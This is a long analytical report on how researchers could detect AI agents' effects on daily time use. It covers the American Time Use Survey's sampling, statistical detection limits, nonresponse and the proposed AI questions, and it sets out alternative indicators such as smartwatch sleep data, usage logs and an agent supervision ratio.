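Women have caught up with men as users of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor*, the share of active users with typically feminine first names rose from 17.6 percent just after ChatGPT's release to 52.4 percent by June 2025. Yet *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better ‘Coparent’ Than Men*, from June 2026, cites a 2025 study in which women were over 20 percent less likely than men to use generative AI in their everyday lives. Both findings could be right, because the study covers generative AI in general rather than just ChatGPT and may use older data, but neither shows who uses AI to run a household.

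If mothers and fathers each use AI for the planning they already do, mothers will save more time because they do more planning, but they will also do more of the work of instructing the AI and checking its output. If mostly fathers use it, and mostly for their jobs or hobbies, the time spent planning for the family will hardly change.

Differences by income are better documented, though the figures are older. The browsing study gives the share of households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer:

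| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |

The gap in ChatGPT use between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, which Blank and colleagues describe as a widening divide. In relative terms, the gap narrowed slightly, from 1.7 times as many users to 1.5 times. The age gap was larger. By the end of 2024, 24.1 percent of young households had used ChatGPT, compared with 10.6 percent of old ones. The data leave out phones, so they may exaggerate the income gap if poorer households more often go online only by phone.

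A gap of this size has little effect on the average time saved. If every household that used ChatGPT saved the 58 minutes a week that parents report, the high-income group would gain only about four minutes a week more per household than the low-income group. The tools' capabilities may matter more than how many people have tried one. In 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, an assistant that offers help before its user asks, only for subscribers to Pro, the company's most expensive plan for individuals. If assistants that can anticipate a family's needs keep reaching the highest-paying customers first, richer households will be the first to hand over the part of the mental load that ordinary chatbots leave with parents.

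## What time diaries can and cannot detect

American parents say AI saves them eight minutes a day, but that figure is a guess. In a time diary, people record only what they did. The United States has collected diaries continuously since 2003 in the American Time Use Survey, so it is an obvious place to look for an effect of AI agents on the average day. The survey would probably show a large change that built up over a decade. A change of a few minutes, or one confined to a tenth of the population, could go undetected for years.

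### One interview, from sampling to published table

Ellen, an invented respondent, is 41 and lives with her husband and their eight-year-old son. Her household has just finished the last of its eight interviews for the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment. The Census Bureau, which conducts the time-use survey, selects about 2,050 such households a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*. It then picks one person aged 15 or over at random from each household, in this case Ellen, so her husband does not fill in a diary.

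The Census Bureau also randomly assigns her a day of the week, in her case Tuesday. An interviewer phones her up to seven times on Wednesday. If she doesn't answer, the interviewer tries again on the following Wednesdays, for up to eight weeks. She can't switch to a more convenient day. In a 2001 field test, letting people switch raised the response rate by about 4 percentage points but produced too many interviews on Wednesdays and too few on Fridays.

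A time-diary interviewer phones Ellen and takes her through Tuesday in order, from 4 a.m. until 4 a.m. on Wednesday. She says what she did, how long it lasted and, for most activities, where she was and who was with her. Suppose she spent ten minutes that evening telling an AI agent to plan her son's birthday party, then forty minutes cooking, during which she checked the agent's work twice. The interviewer records only the main activity at each moment, so the diary shows ten minutes of planning and forty of cooking but omits the two checks. The interviewer then asks a few questions about paid work, childcare, volunteering and eldercare. These interviews take about 20 minutes on average.

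Coders then give each activity a six-digit code. Planning a party counts as household management whether Ellen uses an AI agent or a pencil. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026) explains that every diary is coded twice, never by the interviewer, and an adjudicator settles any differences. The bureau throws out diaries with fewer than five activities, or with more than three hours that the respondent can't or won't account for.

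Finally, the bureau gives Ellen's diary a weight, the number of person-days it stands for. The weight is larger if people like her were less likely to be selected or to answer. The published average for an activity is

average = Σ(wᵢ × Tᵢ) / Σwᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the time respondent i spent on it and wᵢ is that respondent's weight.

The weights make a real difference, because half the sample reports on a Saturday or Sunday. In 2025 people slept 8.76 hours on weekdays and 9.68 hours on weekends and holidays. A plain average of the two is 9.22 hours. Giving weekends their proper share of the week yields

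(5/7) × 8.76 + (2/7) × 9.68 ≈ 9.02 hours,

which is 12 minutes less and almost exactly the published figure.

### The average American day in 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives these averages for 2025, in hours a day:

| | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 9.03 | 8.93 | 9.13 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |
| Work and related activities | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |
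| Household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Household management (part of household activities) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Caring for household members | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

These averages cover everyone aged 15 and over on all seven days of the week, so the figure for work includes retired people and Sundays. Full-time employees averaged 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked. Sleep includes naps and time spent lying awake, which helps explain why the figure is almost two hours higher than wrist recorders measure in industrial societies. The household activities category leaves out childcare and shopping, so it is narrower than household production.

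Household management includes paperwork and planning, the part of housework that AI can most easily take over. On a given day, 18.6 percent of people do any, and they spend an average of 55 minutes on it. The average across all people is only ten minutes a day, so if AI eliminated all of it, average time on household activities would fall by ten minutes. Much of the mental load doesn't appear in time diaries, because someone who remembers a dentist's appointment while driving is recorded as driving.

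The same release shows that the survey is good at detecting slow changes. Between 2015 and 2025, time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, and time spent socialising fell from 41 to 35. The rise in games and computer use averages little more than a minute a year, which is too small to detect by comparing one year with the next but clear over a decade.

### How small a change the survey can detect

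Two years' averages differ a little even if nobody's habits have changed, because the survey reaches different people each year. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a survey of a given size would usually pick up. For two years with n diaries each, it is

2.8 × SD × √(D × 2/n).

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much time spent on the activity varies from one person's day to another's. D is the design effect, the factor by which unequal weights and other features of the sample increase the variance. Interviewing so many people about weekends is enough to raise D to roughly 1.2. The 2 is there because both years' averages contain error.

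The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. For the survey to find a significant change four times out of five, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold.

Suppose sleep has a standard deviation of 130 minutes and the design effect is 1.5. The survey interviewed about 6,100 people in 2025, so the threshold for the whole sample is

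2.8 × 130 × √(1.5 × 2/6,100) ≈ 8 minutes.

The threshold for a group of 600 people is 26 minutes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally uses a 90 percent confidence level instead of 95. That lowers the multiplier to about 2.5 and the whole-sample threshold to about 7 minutes, but it also produces more false alarms.

Published errors suggest that these assumptions are about right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 1220-0175 Supporting Statement B* (2019) gives the standard error of each 2017 average as a share of the average itself. It is 0.3 percent for personal care, which is mostly sleep, and 1.7 percent for household activities. At the response rates of the time, the survey produced about 10,200 usable diaries a year. With 6,100, errors should be about

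√(10,200/6,100) ≈ 1.29

times as large. The table applies these scaled errors to the 2025 averages, in minutes a day.

| | Average in 2025 | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including sleep | 588 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Leisure and sports | 310 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Work and related activities | 199 | 4.1 | 16 |
| Household activities | 119 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Caring for household members | 29 | 1.0 | 4 |

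The threshold for detecting a change in personal care time could be anywhere from 7.5 to 10.5 minutes, because the published error has only one significant digit. Quarterly figures are more frequent, but their errors in 2017 were nearly twice as large, so a change between two quarters would have to be nearly twice as large to be detected.

Suppose everyone in the country, parent or not, saved the eight minutes a day that parents report, and all of it came out of household activities. The survey would have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a statistically significant fall between two years. Its chances are better in a narrow category. If household management has a standard deviation of 40 minutes (a guess), the survey could detect a change of 2.5 minutes, which is a quarter of all the time people spend on it.

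Changes in the division of labour are harder to detect. Women spend 48 minutes a day more than men on household activities. Measuring a change in that gap takes four averages, one for each sex in each year, and each comes from only half the sample. If men's days vary about as much as women's, the gap would have to widen or narrow by about 21 minutes to be detected.

### When only some people change

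New technologies usually reach some people before others, and this dilutes their effect on an average:

change in the average = share of people affected × change for each of them.

If agents cost 10 percent of people 20 minutes of sleep a night, average sleep falls by

0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes,

a quarter of what the survey can detect. Twenty minutes is a serious loss for the people concerned, about half the summer difference between the Toba/Qom with and without electric light.

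The error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a two-minute change would take nearly 100,000 diaries a year, about 16 times as many as in 2025. The survey costs about $6 million a year, according to the volume on costs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*. At the same cost per diary, that many would cost almost $100 million a year. Even a modest expansion looks unlikely. In *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, Woods and Denton (2025) replied for the bureau that budget constraints ruled out a larger sample.

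Knowing which respondents use agents would help. With 610 users and 5,490 non-users in one year's sample, the smallest detectable difference in sleep between the two groups is about 19 minutes, so a 20-minute loss would be barely detectable. But the same gap could appear if people who already slept less were more likely to adopt agents, a selection problem that also affects ActivTrak's comparisons. Researchers can't check for this with the survey because each person is interviewed only once.

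Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design on these same diaries, which avoids some of these problems but can only detect larger effects. If we split the survey into two equal halves by AI exposure, the change in sleep must differ between them by at least 16 minutes to be detectable. If agent use is 25 percentage points more common in the more exposed half, each user would have to lose over an hour of sleep to produce that difference.

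Counting people can work better than averaging minutes. Suppose the share of people who do any paid work after 9 p.m. rises from 10 to 15 percent, because some of them now spend five minutes checking on an agent. Average working time rises by

0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes,

which no diary survey could find. The five-point rise in the share of people is well above the threshold of about two points. This works only if respondents remember a five-minute check the next day and think it worth mentioning, and the interviewer doesn't ask about it specifically.

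### Falling response and a missing autumn

A 2001 field test for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey reached a response rate of 69 percent without paying anyone. The survey's response rate averaged 45.1 percent in 2016–18 and 35.7 percent in 2021–23. In the field test, $40 payments raised the rate to 83 percent, but the bureau judged that paying everyone would cost too much, and it now sends $10 to a few groups that are hard to reach. The *American Time Use Survey Technical Note* gives roughly 7,700 interviews for 2024. The 2025 total was 6,100, a fifth fewer, though the government shutdown accounts for some of that drop.

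Fewer diaries mean larger random errors, which the thresholds above take into account. They don't take account of bias, which arises if the people who answer spend their time differently from those who don't. Before any correction by weighting,

bias = (1 − r) × d,

where r is the response rate and d is the difference between the two groups. Suppose people who answer sleep ten minutes longer than people who don't. When the response rate fell from 45.1 to 35.7 percent, the bias would have grown from 5.5 to 6.4 minutes. Average sleep would appear to rise by about a minute although nobody slept any longer, and that is half the size of the two-minute effect in the example above.

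The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that researchers have looked for nonresponse bias many times and mostly found little. One exception is volunteering, since people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys. A comparison using 2014 data found that respondents and non-respondents were about equally likely to have jobs. These results are reassuring about the past, but most come from years when far more people answered, and they don't cover the effects of AI. People who hand their calls and messages to an AI assistant may be harder to reach by phone, in which case the survey would lose the people whose answers are most needed to measure those effects.

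The federal government shutdown left a different kind of gap. Interviewing stopped from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so no diaries exist for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November. The bureau did not extend the eight-week calling period afterwards, and response among the affected households was low even though interviewers worked extra hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*, diaries from the 49 days between 12 November and 30 December now represent the entire 92-day quarter. Those 49 days include Thanksgiving and Christmas.

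Most of the data for autumn 2025 is missing. Time use has varied little between seasons in the past, so the effect on the annual averages may be small, but the bureau says it can't quantify it. The gap matters more for measuring AI's effects, because 2025 would otherwise have been a useful baseline from before agents were common. Any difference between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 could come from agents, the missing data, or both.

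### Background activity and the other partner

The survey stopped recording most secondary activities for practical reasons. A paper diary needs only an extra column, but a phone interviewer has to ask "Were you doing anything else?" after every activity, which soon tires people. In early tests, respondents also couldn't say how long their secondary activities had lasted. Until 2012, interviewers noted any that people volunteered, but a study found that these notes captured much less time than a diary column does, and the bureau stopped collecting them.

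Childcare is the exception, and it shows how much time can go unrecorded. In 2025, adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else. The methods handbook for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* gives music as an example of what the survey misses. Most people listen to music while doing other things, so the published figure is probably too low. People will probably check on agents while doing other things too. Ellen's diary already leaves out her two looks at the party plan, and it would also miss any increase in how often she looks.

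Because the survey interviews only one person per household, it misses most of what happens between partners. If the agent takes over Ellen's planning and her husband then stops helping with it, her diary may show less household management, but the survey would not record the drop in his. The averages for men and women would reveal a shift only if it went the same way in most couples. Woods and Denton say the bureau considered interviewing more than one member of each household when it designed the survey, but decided against it because of cost and doubts about data quality. The question about who was in the room does give some information on synchrony, such as how often people eat alone.

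The bureau is testing an online version that people would fill in themselves, which might improve response and would have room for a column of secondary activities. About 800 people completed a pilot in 2023–24. In an earlier test, people could manage the online diary, but their answers differed from those given by phone. The bureau has not set a date for moving the survey online. If it does so while AI agents are spreading, the change of method could produce a jump in the results that looks like an effect of AI. Running both methods for a year would let researchers measure that jump.

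### The questions about AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026), a notice published on 10 July 2026, proposes adding questions about AI to the survey for two years from January 2027. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the bureau's reasons. No federal survey yet links a person's use of AI to a full record of their day. The new questions would cover whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. Combined with the rest of the interview, the answers would show how AI use differs between occupations and other groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure.

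When FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported on the questions in July, they still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal surveys. The comment period closed on 8 September, and there seems to be no public record of a decision yet.

If interviews start on time, the first full year of answers could appear with the 2027 results in mid-2028, and both years in mid-2029. Publication might take slightly longer. Results from another two-year set of questions, on leave and flexible work in 2024–25, came out in late August 2026, two months after the main release, according to the home page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*. Someone who starts using an agent in January 2027 would therefore first appear in published figures about a year and a half later.

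The answers would let researchers compare the days of people who use AI for household planning with those of similar people who don't, instead of inferring use from occupation. With two years of diaries and 10 percent of people using agents, the smallest detectable difference in sleep falls from 19 minutes to about 13. Selection would still be a problem, and there will be no answers from before 2027 for comparison. The questions would also need to ask about particular activities in the diary to show, as the bureau says the data will, "when, how, and for which tasks people use AI tools". A single question about whether Ellen used AI yesterday wouldn't show whether she used it at her desk or over dinner.

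An expert group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, advises that surveys ask only about conscious use of AI. This is sensible, because people can't report on the software that filters their email or ranks their search results. But as companies build AI into ordinary programs, people may stop noticing it, and reported use could level off while actual use keeps rising.

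Agents add to this problem because they can work while the user is doing something else. Suppose Ellen sets up an agent on Sunday to sort the school's emails every night. On Tuesday it works for an hour while she sleeps. If the interviewer asks whether she used AI on Tuesday, she could truthfully say no. Even if she says yes, the diary will show only that she was asleep during that hour. To capture the agent's work, the survey would have to ask separately whether any AI system did something for her that day while she wasn't present, and how often she had to step in.

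### Diaries in Britain, France and the rest of Europe

Britain's online diaries reach researchers faster than American diaries do. The 2025 and 2026 British waves both came out in October 2026, while American diaries from 2026 will not appear until mid-2027. The British diaries also record secondary activities, which the American survey mostly leaves out.

People who are comfortable filling in a diary on a screen may also be quicker to take up AI, so the sample for an online diary could lean towards AI users. The American bureau looked at other diary surveys and found that people who filled in the diary more than a day late listed 14 to 25 percent fewer activities than people who kept it as they went along. A difference in fragmentation between a British diary and an American one may therefore come partly from how much people forgot, so it is safer to compare each country with its own earlier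 results.

France's 2025–26 survey is much larger, at 20,000 households. If each household supplied one usable diary, and sleep varied as much as in the American example, the smallest change that two such surveys could detect would be about 4.5 minutes instead of 8. Reaching that precision would require a second survey of the same size. For now, the French data can serve as a detailed baseline, collected while AI agents were only starting to spread.

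The European diary comes closest to recording how an agent changes an evening, because it has columns for secondary activities and for the use of a digital device. Ellen could write "cooking" in four of its ten-minute rows, add "checking the party plan" as a secondary activity in two of them, and mark device use in both. A researcher could then see how many times she checked, when, and what else she was doing. But she would have to enter a thirty-second glance as ten minutes or leave it out, and the device column alone would not distinguish checking the plan from reading the recipe.

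## Faster indicators of a change in daily rhythm

American time diaries take six to eighteen months to appear in published figures. Smartwatches, phones and office software record when people do things as they happen, but each covers only its own users, and nobody designed them to study time use. They also produce so much data that an analyst can find a pattern to fit almost any theory, so it is safer to choose the indicators before looking at the data. We can draw six from the history of earlier technologies.

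### Indicators from past surprises

In the table, "established" means that researchers already publish the measure with a stable definition. "Proposed" means that nobody seems to publish it regularly.

| Surprise | Measure that would have revealed it | Counterpart for AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light moved bedtimes later but shortened sleep only in some places | Time of falling asleep, and how much it varies between nights | The same person's sleep on nights with and without an agent running | Sleep measures established, link to agents proposed |
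| People with washing machines washed more | Loads of laundry, as well as hours | Letters, meal plans or reports finished, as well as hours | Proposed |
| Housewives took over work from laundries and delivery men | Tasks that households pay others to do | Spending on tutors, tax preparers and travel agents | Established for childcare, otherwise proposed |
| Women and men gained unequally | Hours by sex within couples | Each partner's minutes of planning and of checking agents | Established where both partners keep diaries, agent minutes proposed |
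| Night shifts and constant connection cost people shared hours | Hours when both partners are awake and free | Share of evenings free of work, including checks on agents | Shared hours established, agent checks proposed |
| Early washing machines needed someone standing beside them | Minutes of attendance per hour of running | Human minutes of supervision per hour of agent work | Proposed |

Counting tasks may be the hardest of these, because no regular survey records how many letters or meal plans a household produces. Without a count, a full rebound, in which households spend all the time they save on more of the same tasks, would look the same as no saving.

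Childcare is the best-covered example of work that moves between households and paid providers. The Federal Reserve's *Living Arrangements and Care Work* reports on an annual survey that asks American parents about paid and unpaid childcare. Among parents with a child under 13, 44 percent used some unpaid care. But an AI agent can't look after a toddler, so questions about tutoring, tax returns and legal letters would be more useful. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, 27 percent of users reported savings on services they would otherwise have had to buy. These were fairly regular Claude users, and many may have meant services for their jobs. Even if household spending clearly fell, we would need time-use diaries to interpret the change, because a family that stops paying a tutor has taken on work only if a parent now spends time teaching.

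The American survey collects only one diary per household, and researchers studying couples can only partly make up for that. To study working from home in two-earner couples, *Who Is Doing the Chores and Childcare in Dual-Earner Couples* estimated whether the respondent's partner worked at home from how common that was in the partner's occupation. The same method could estimate a partner's AI use, but it couldn't show how a particular couple divides the work. AI companies' records are not much help either. Women made up only 12 percent of the people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude.

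### Measuring a divided day

For a single activity, a simple measure of fragmentation is the number of breaks per hour:

F = (n − 1) / T,

where n is the number of separate stretches and T is the total time in hours. In an invented example, Leila does eight hours of paid work and two hours of childcare on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday she works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and then looks after her daughter until 7. On Tuesday her day looks like this:

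| Time | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00–7:45 a.m. | Childcare | 45 |
| 8:00 a.m.–12:00 | Paid work | 240 |
| 12:00–12:15 p.m. | Childcare (a call from school) | 15 |
| 12:15–2:45 p.m. | Paid work | 150 |
| 2:45–3:15 p.m. | Childcare | 30 |
| 3:15–4:35 p.m. | Paid work | 80 |
| 6:00–6:30 p.m. | Childcare | 30 |
| 9:00–9:10 p.m. | Paid work (checking an agent) | 10 |

For paid work, F is 0 on Monday and 3/8, or about 0.4 breaks an hour, on Tuesday.

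In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*, published an article by MinJee Keh and Yu-Ling Chang that counts work and care together. They define fragmentation as the number of separate work and care episodes in a day, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Counted the Hours and Missed the Day* (2026). By that count Leila has two episodes on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Using American Time Use Survey diaries from 2018 to 2023, Keh and Chang found that men and women who combined jobs with caring differed more in how their days were divided than in total hours, and that occupation made only a modest difference.

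*Examining Trends and Disparities in Time-Based Work-Family Burden and Conflict* (Keh and Chang, 2024) is an earlier analysis covering 10,746 workers and the years up to 2021. It found that women spent 15 minutes less a day than men on work and care combined, but had 0.84 more episodes. Total time alone would have suggested that men had the harder day.

The same analysis shows that the number of episodes can mislead. During the pandemic it fell slightly, by 0.23, while the share of paid work that people did with a child or older relative present rose by 1.5 percentage points. Probably more parents were working and minding children at once, which appears in a diary as one long stretch of work. Keh and Chang therefore track this overlap separately, and a study of agents would also have to track checks that people make during other activities.

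Breaks per hour and episode counts also treat a ten-minute break like a three-hour one. An alternative that gives weight to length is

D = 1 − Σ(tᵢ / T)²,

where tᵢ is the length of each stretch. D is the chance that two randomly chosen minutes of the activity fall in different stretches. Leila's paid work on Tuesday has a D of 0.624. If she had added the ten evening minutes to her afternoon instead, D would have been 0.617, which is almost the same, while her count of episodes would have fallen from eight to seven. The count is better for detecting short checks on agents, and D is better for finding days that people have split into large pieces. Where the check falls matters as well. At 9 p.m. it adds one episode, but in the middle of the half-hour with her daughter it would add two, because it would also cut the childcare in half.

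Days like Leila's were common before agents. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of parents with full-time jobs, 70 percent said they dealt with parenting tasks while working, and 59 percent said they dealt with work while with their children. An indicator for agents has to detect a change from those levels.

### Watches, phones and electricity meters

The table lists the main sources that could provide indicators within days or weeks.

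| Source | What it records | Who or what is missing | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatches and rings | Movement and pulse, from which software estimates sleep | People who don't own one or take it off at night | The next morning |
| Phone and app logs | Screen use and the app in use | Other devices, and everything people do away from a screen | The same day |
| Messages and meetings | Times of emails, chats and calls | Work away from a computer or in rival software | The same day for the provider, months later for the public |
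| Code | Time of each change | Private projects, and everyone who doesn't write code | Within a day |
| Electricity demand | Total use in an area, hour by hour | Any sign of who used it, or for what | Within about a day |
| AI companies' records | Time and type of each request | People who use another company's AI, or none | The same day for the company, weeks or months later for the public |

Sleep records are probably the most useful of these faster indicators. One week of wrist recordings was enough to show the winter gap between the two Toba/Qom communities. A consumer smartwatch is less transparent than a research recorder, since its maker can change the software that estimates sleep, but it records the same person for months, so that person's later sleep can be compared with their earlier sleep.

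Suppose one person's sleep varies by 70 minutes from night to night, and we average 30 nights before and 30 nights after the person starts using agents. The random error in that person's change is 70 × √(2/30), or about 18 minutes. If people's sleep habits also drift by about 20 minutes for unrelated reasons, the two together give a standard deviation of 27 minutes. With 600 new users and 600 similar people who don't use agents, the minimum detectable change is

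2.8 × 27 × √(2/600) ≈ 4 minutes,

compared with 26 minutes for two diary samples of 600. The watches gain this precision only for the sort of people who wear them to bed, and people may well start using agents just when they get busier.

A phone log can give a rough bedtime from the last time someone used the screen, but records from one device can mislead about a person's whole day. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of its Copilot chatbot, classified 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. On desktop computers, work and careers was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On phones, health and fitness came first at every hour of the day. Someone with only the phone records would have concluded that the working day made no difference to the main use of Copilot.

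Electricity demand covers nearly everyone, so it is a good indicator of a shift that a whole population makes on a known date. *Daylight Time and Energy* (Kellogg and Wolff, 2008) used half-hourly demand from Australia, where some states put their clocks forward about two months early for the 2000 Sydney Olympics. Demand fell in the evening and rose in the morning, with no clear saving overall. AI agents will spread gradually, however, and any change in people's hours would have only a small effect on demand. In a typical American area with a million homes, if a tenth of them keep 200 watts of lights and screens on late, demand rises by 20 megawatts. That is well under 1 percent of the total, and a mild night could hide it. New data centres could also raise night-time demand while everyone nearby is asleep.

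### Messages, meetings and code

In 2025 Microsoft published an analysis of emails, chats and meetings in its office software, under the label "infinite workday". Meetings that started after 8 p.m. were up 16 percent on the year before, and by 10 p.m. 29 percent of active workers were back in their inboxes. These percentages don't show how common late work is, because they come without the share of meetings that start after 8 p.m. or the share of employees who are active at 10 p.m. If one employee in ten is active at 10 p.m., about 3 percent of all employees are reading email. The 16 percent increase could mean that late meetings rose from 1 percent of all meetings to 1.16 percent.

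The most widely repeated figure was 275 interruptions a day. Axios' *Welcome to the "infinite workday"* (2025) reported that apps interrupt workers this often during an eight-hour day, or every 1.75 minutes. According to Microsoft's notes on method, the figure covers all 24 hours and only the fifth of users who receive the most messages, meeting invitations and emails. The mistake was easy to make because Microsoft's own summary doesn't clearly separate the 275 from a figure for core working hours.

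Microsoft also sells the AI agents it recommends in the analysis as "a way out of the mire", so it has an interest in making office life look unmanageable. It left out customers in the European Union and in education, and didn't compare the evenings of employees who have AI tools with those of employees who don't. Still, such records can reveal a change quickly. Early in the pandemic, Microsoft noticed that the number of chats had grown more outside the usual working day than during it, especially between 6 and 8 p.m., which fits what DeFilippis and colleagues found in lockdown email.

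The timing of code changes used to offer a similar clue, because a change made at 3 a.m. probably meant that a programmer was awake. Amplifying (2026) checked the 1,990 most recent pull requests, or proposed code changes, on public GitHub pages as of 1 December 2026 and found that 17.8 percent carried a visible sign of an AI agent. The true share is probably higher, since agents' work isn't always labeled. More night-time changes may now mean that agents are working while their programmers sleep. The time when a person last typed an instruction is therefore a better indicator of when programmers are awake.

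### AI companies' usage records

Anthropic now samples conversations with Claude every hour, and the topics closely follow the calendar. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, the share of questions about tax was eight times that of an average day in May. It stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Researchers can use these samples to date a sudden change in what people ask about to within a day.

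These indicators are much weaker on how much time people spend. Anthropic publishes each topic's share of conversations at a given time, and a topic's share can rise while its use falls. About 35 percent of chat conversations are personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Suppose Claude had 1,000 conversations on a Wednesday and 600 on a Saturday. Personal conversations would then have fallen from 350 to about 300, even though their share rose. Similarly, the share of conversations asking for sleep advice may peak at around 5 a.m. because few people are doing work such as drafting business emails then.

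This problem is worse in the Copilot study. It ranks topics by how common they are, so philosophy can rise in the ranking at night just because people ask less about other topics. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also sampled about 144,000 conversations every day, so their sample can't show whether total use grew. They all work at Microsoft AI, and a ranking of topics can't support their conclusion that Copilot has become part of "the full texture of human life". A more informative result for daily rhythms is that work was still the main daytime topic on desktops, even though the study excludes people signed in through an employer's or school's account. Some people are evidently doing their jobs on personal accounts, which an employer's records would miss.

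Anthropic found that when people use Claude for work at night or at weekends, a larger share of the tasks belong to well-paid occupations. If agents take up people's evenings, managers and programmers may therefore notice first. But Anthropic infers occupations from the tasks, so it can't tell whether a business plan written late in the evening is a manager's or a student's.

Privacy settings also affect who is in the sample. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's published figures on Codex, its coding agent, come from 0.1 percent of individual users who had agreed to let the company train on their queries, and that a model estimated how long the tasks would take. People who refuse may do more sensitive work and keep different hours. All these companies also benefit when their products appear to be in constant use.

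### Three measures for agents

General records of AI use don't separate the time an agent spends working from the time its user spends on it. Three proposed measures would separate the two.

Tasks started before sleep can be measured as the share of nights on which a person gives an agent a task in the last hour before bed and leaves it running. There is some evidence that this habit exists. *The Overnight Engineer*, a blog post, quotes a March 2026 OpenAI statement that developers "delegate their long-running, hard tasks" to Codex, and describes them doing so at the end of the workday. This could be good or bad for sleep. Someone who starts a job at 6 p.m. may have a free evening, while someone who stays up until 1 a.m. to get the instructions right loses an hour in bed. Finding out which is more common would require linking these tasks to the same person's sleep records on different nights.

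Approvals requested at night are the times between, say, 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. when an agent stops to ask its user for permission or information. The number of requests and the number answered before morning both matter, since an unanswered request disturbs nobody whose phone is silent. Requests could also fall without people being any less involved at night. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that as people gain experience with the coding agent Claude Code, they approve fewer single steps and let it run, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. A steadier measure would be the share of nights with any human input, whether to answer the agent or to stop it.

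The supervision ratio is

s = m / h,

where m is the number of minutes a person spends instructing, watching and checking agents, and h is the number of hours the agents run. Companies can already measure h. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the study adds up agents that run at the same time. That is almost three agents running around the clock.

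Suppose that both kinds of employee spend two hours a day on supervision. The ratio is

120 / 2.5 = 48 minutes per agent-hour

for the median employee and

120 / 71 ≈ 1.7

for the heaviest users. Their agents need far less attention per hour, but supervision takes the same two hours out of each person's day. Anyone who publishes s should therefore publish m beside it.

Measuring m is harder, because usage logs don't record reading. In GitHub Copilot records from June 2026, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that people gave occasional instructions, each of which set off a long automatic run. Their sample averages about 59 calls to an AI model per session. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products. Neither figure measures how long the user spent reading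 the result, so someone who studied a draft for 20 minutes before typing "fine" looks the same as someone who approved it unread.

Definitions will also have to match. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures the agent's running time between two human inputs, but measures supervision over whole sessions. According to a separate report by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is equivalent to a half-time job only if they sit in front of it throughout. OpenAI's study removed long gaps from its running times because they often mean that an agent was paused or waiting for its user. That makes sense for measuring the agent's work, but the gaps may be the most interesting part for studying daily rhythms, because they show how long people let an agent wait while they eat or sleep.

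### Calibrating a fast source against diaries

A fast source can show what is happening between diary surveys if analysts first measure how far its results differ from those of the diaries. Both must measure the same thing, such as the share of people who do any paid work after 9 p.m. Analysts correct for who is in the fast source, compare it with the diaries over a period that both cover, and adjust its later figures by the remaining difference.

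Suppose an app records evening work for a panel of volunteers, 60 percent of whom have office jobs, compared with 30 percent of the population. Suppose also that diaries for 2026 show the true share of evening workers is 10 percent.

| Share working after 9 p.m. | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers in the panel | 22% | 29% |
| Everyone else in the panel | 7% | 8% |
| Whole panel | 16.0% | 20.6% |
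| Panel with the population's mix of jobs | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| After subtracting the 1.5-point gap from the diaries | 10.0% | 12.8% |

The fourth row comes from giving each group its share of the population:

0.3 × 22 + 0.7 × 7 = 11.5.

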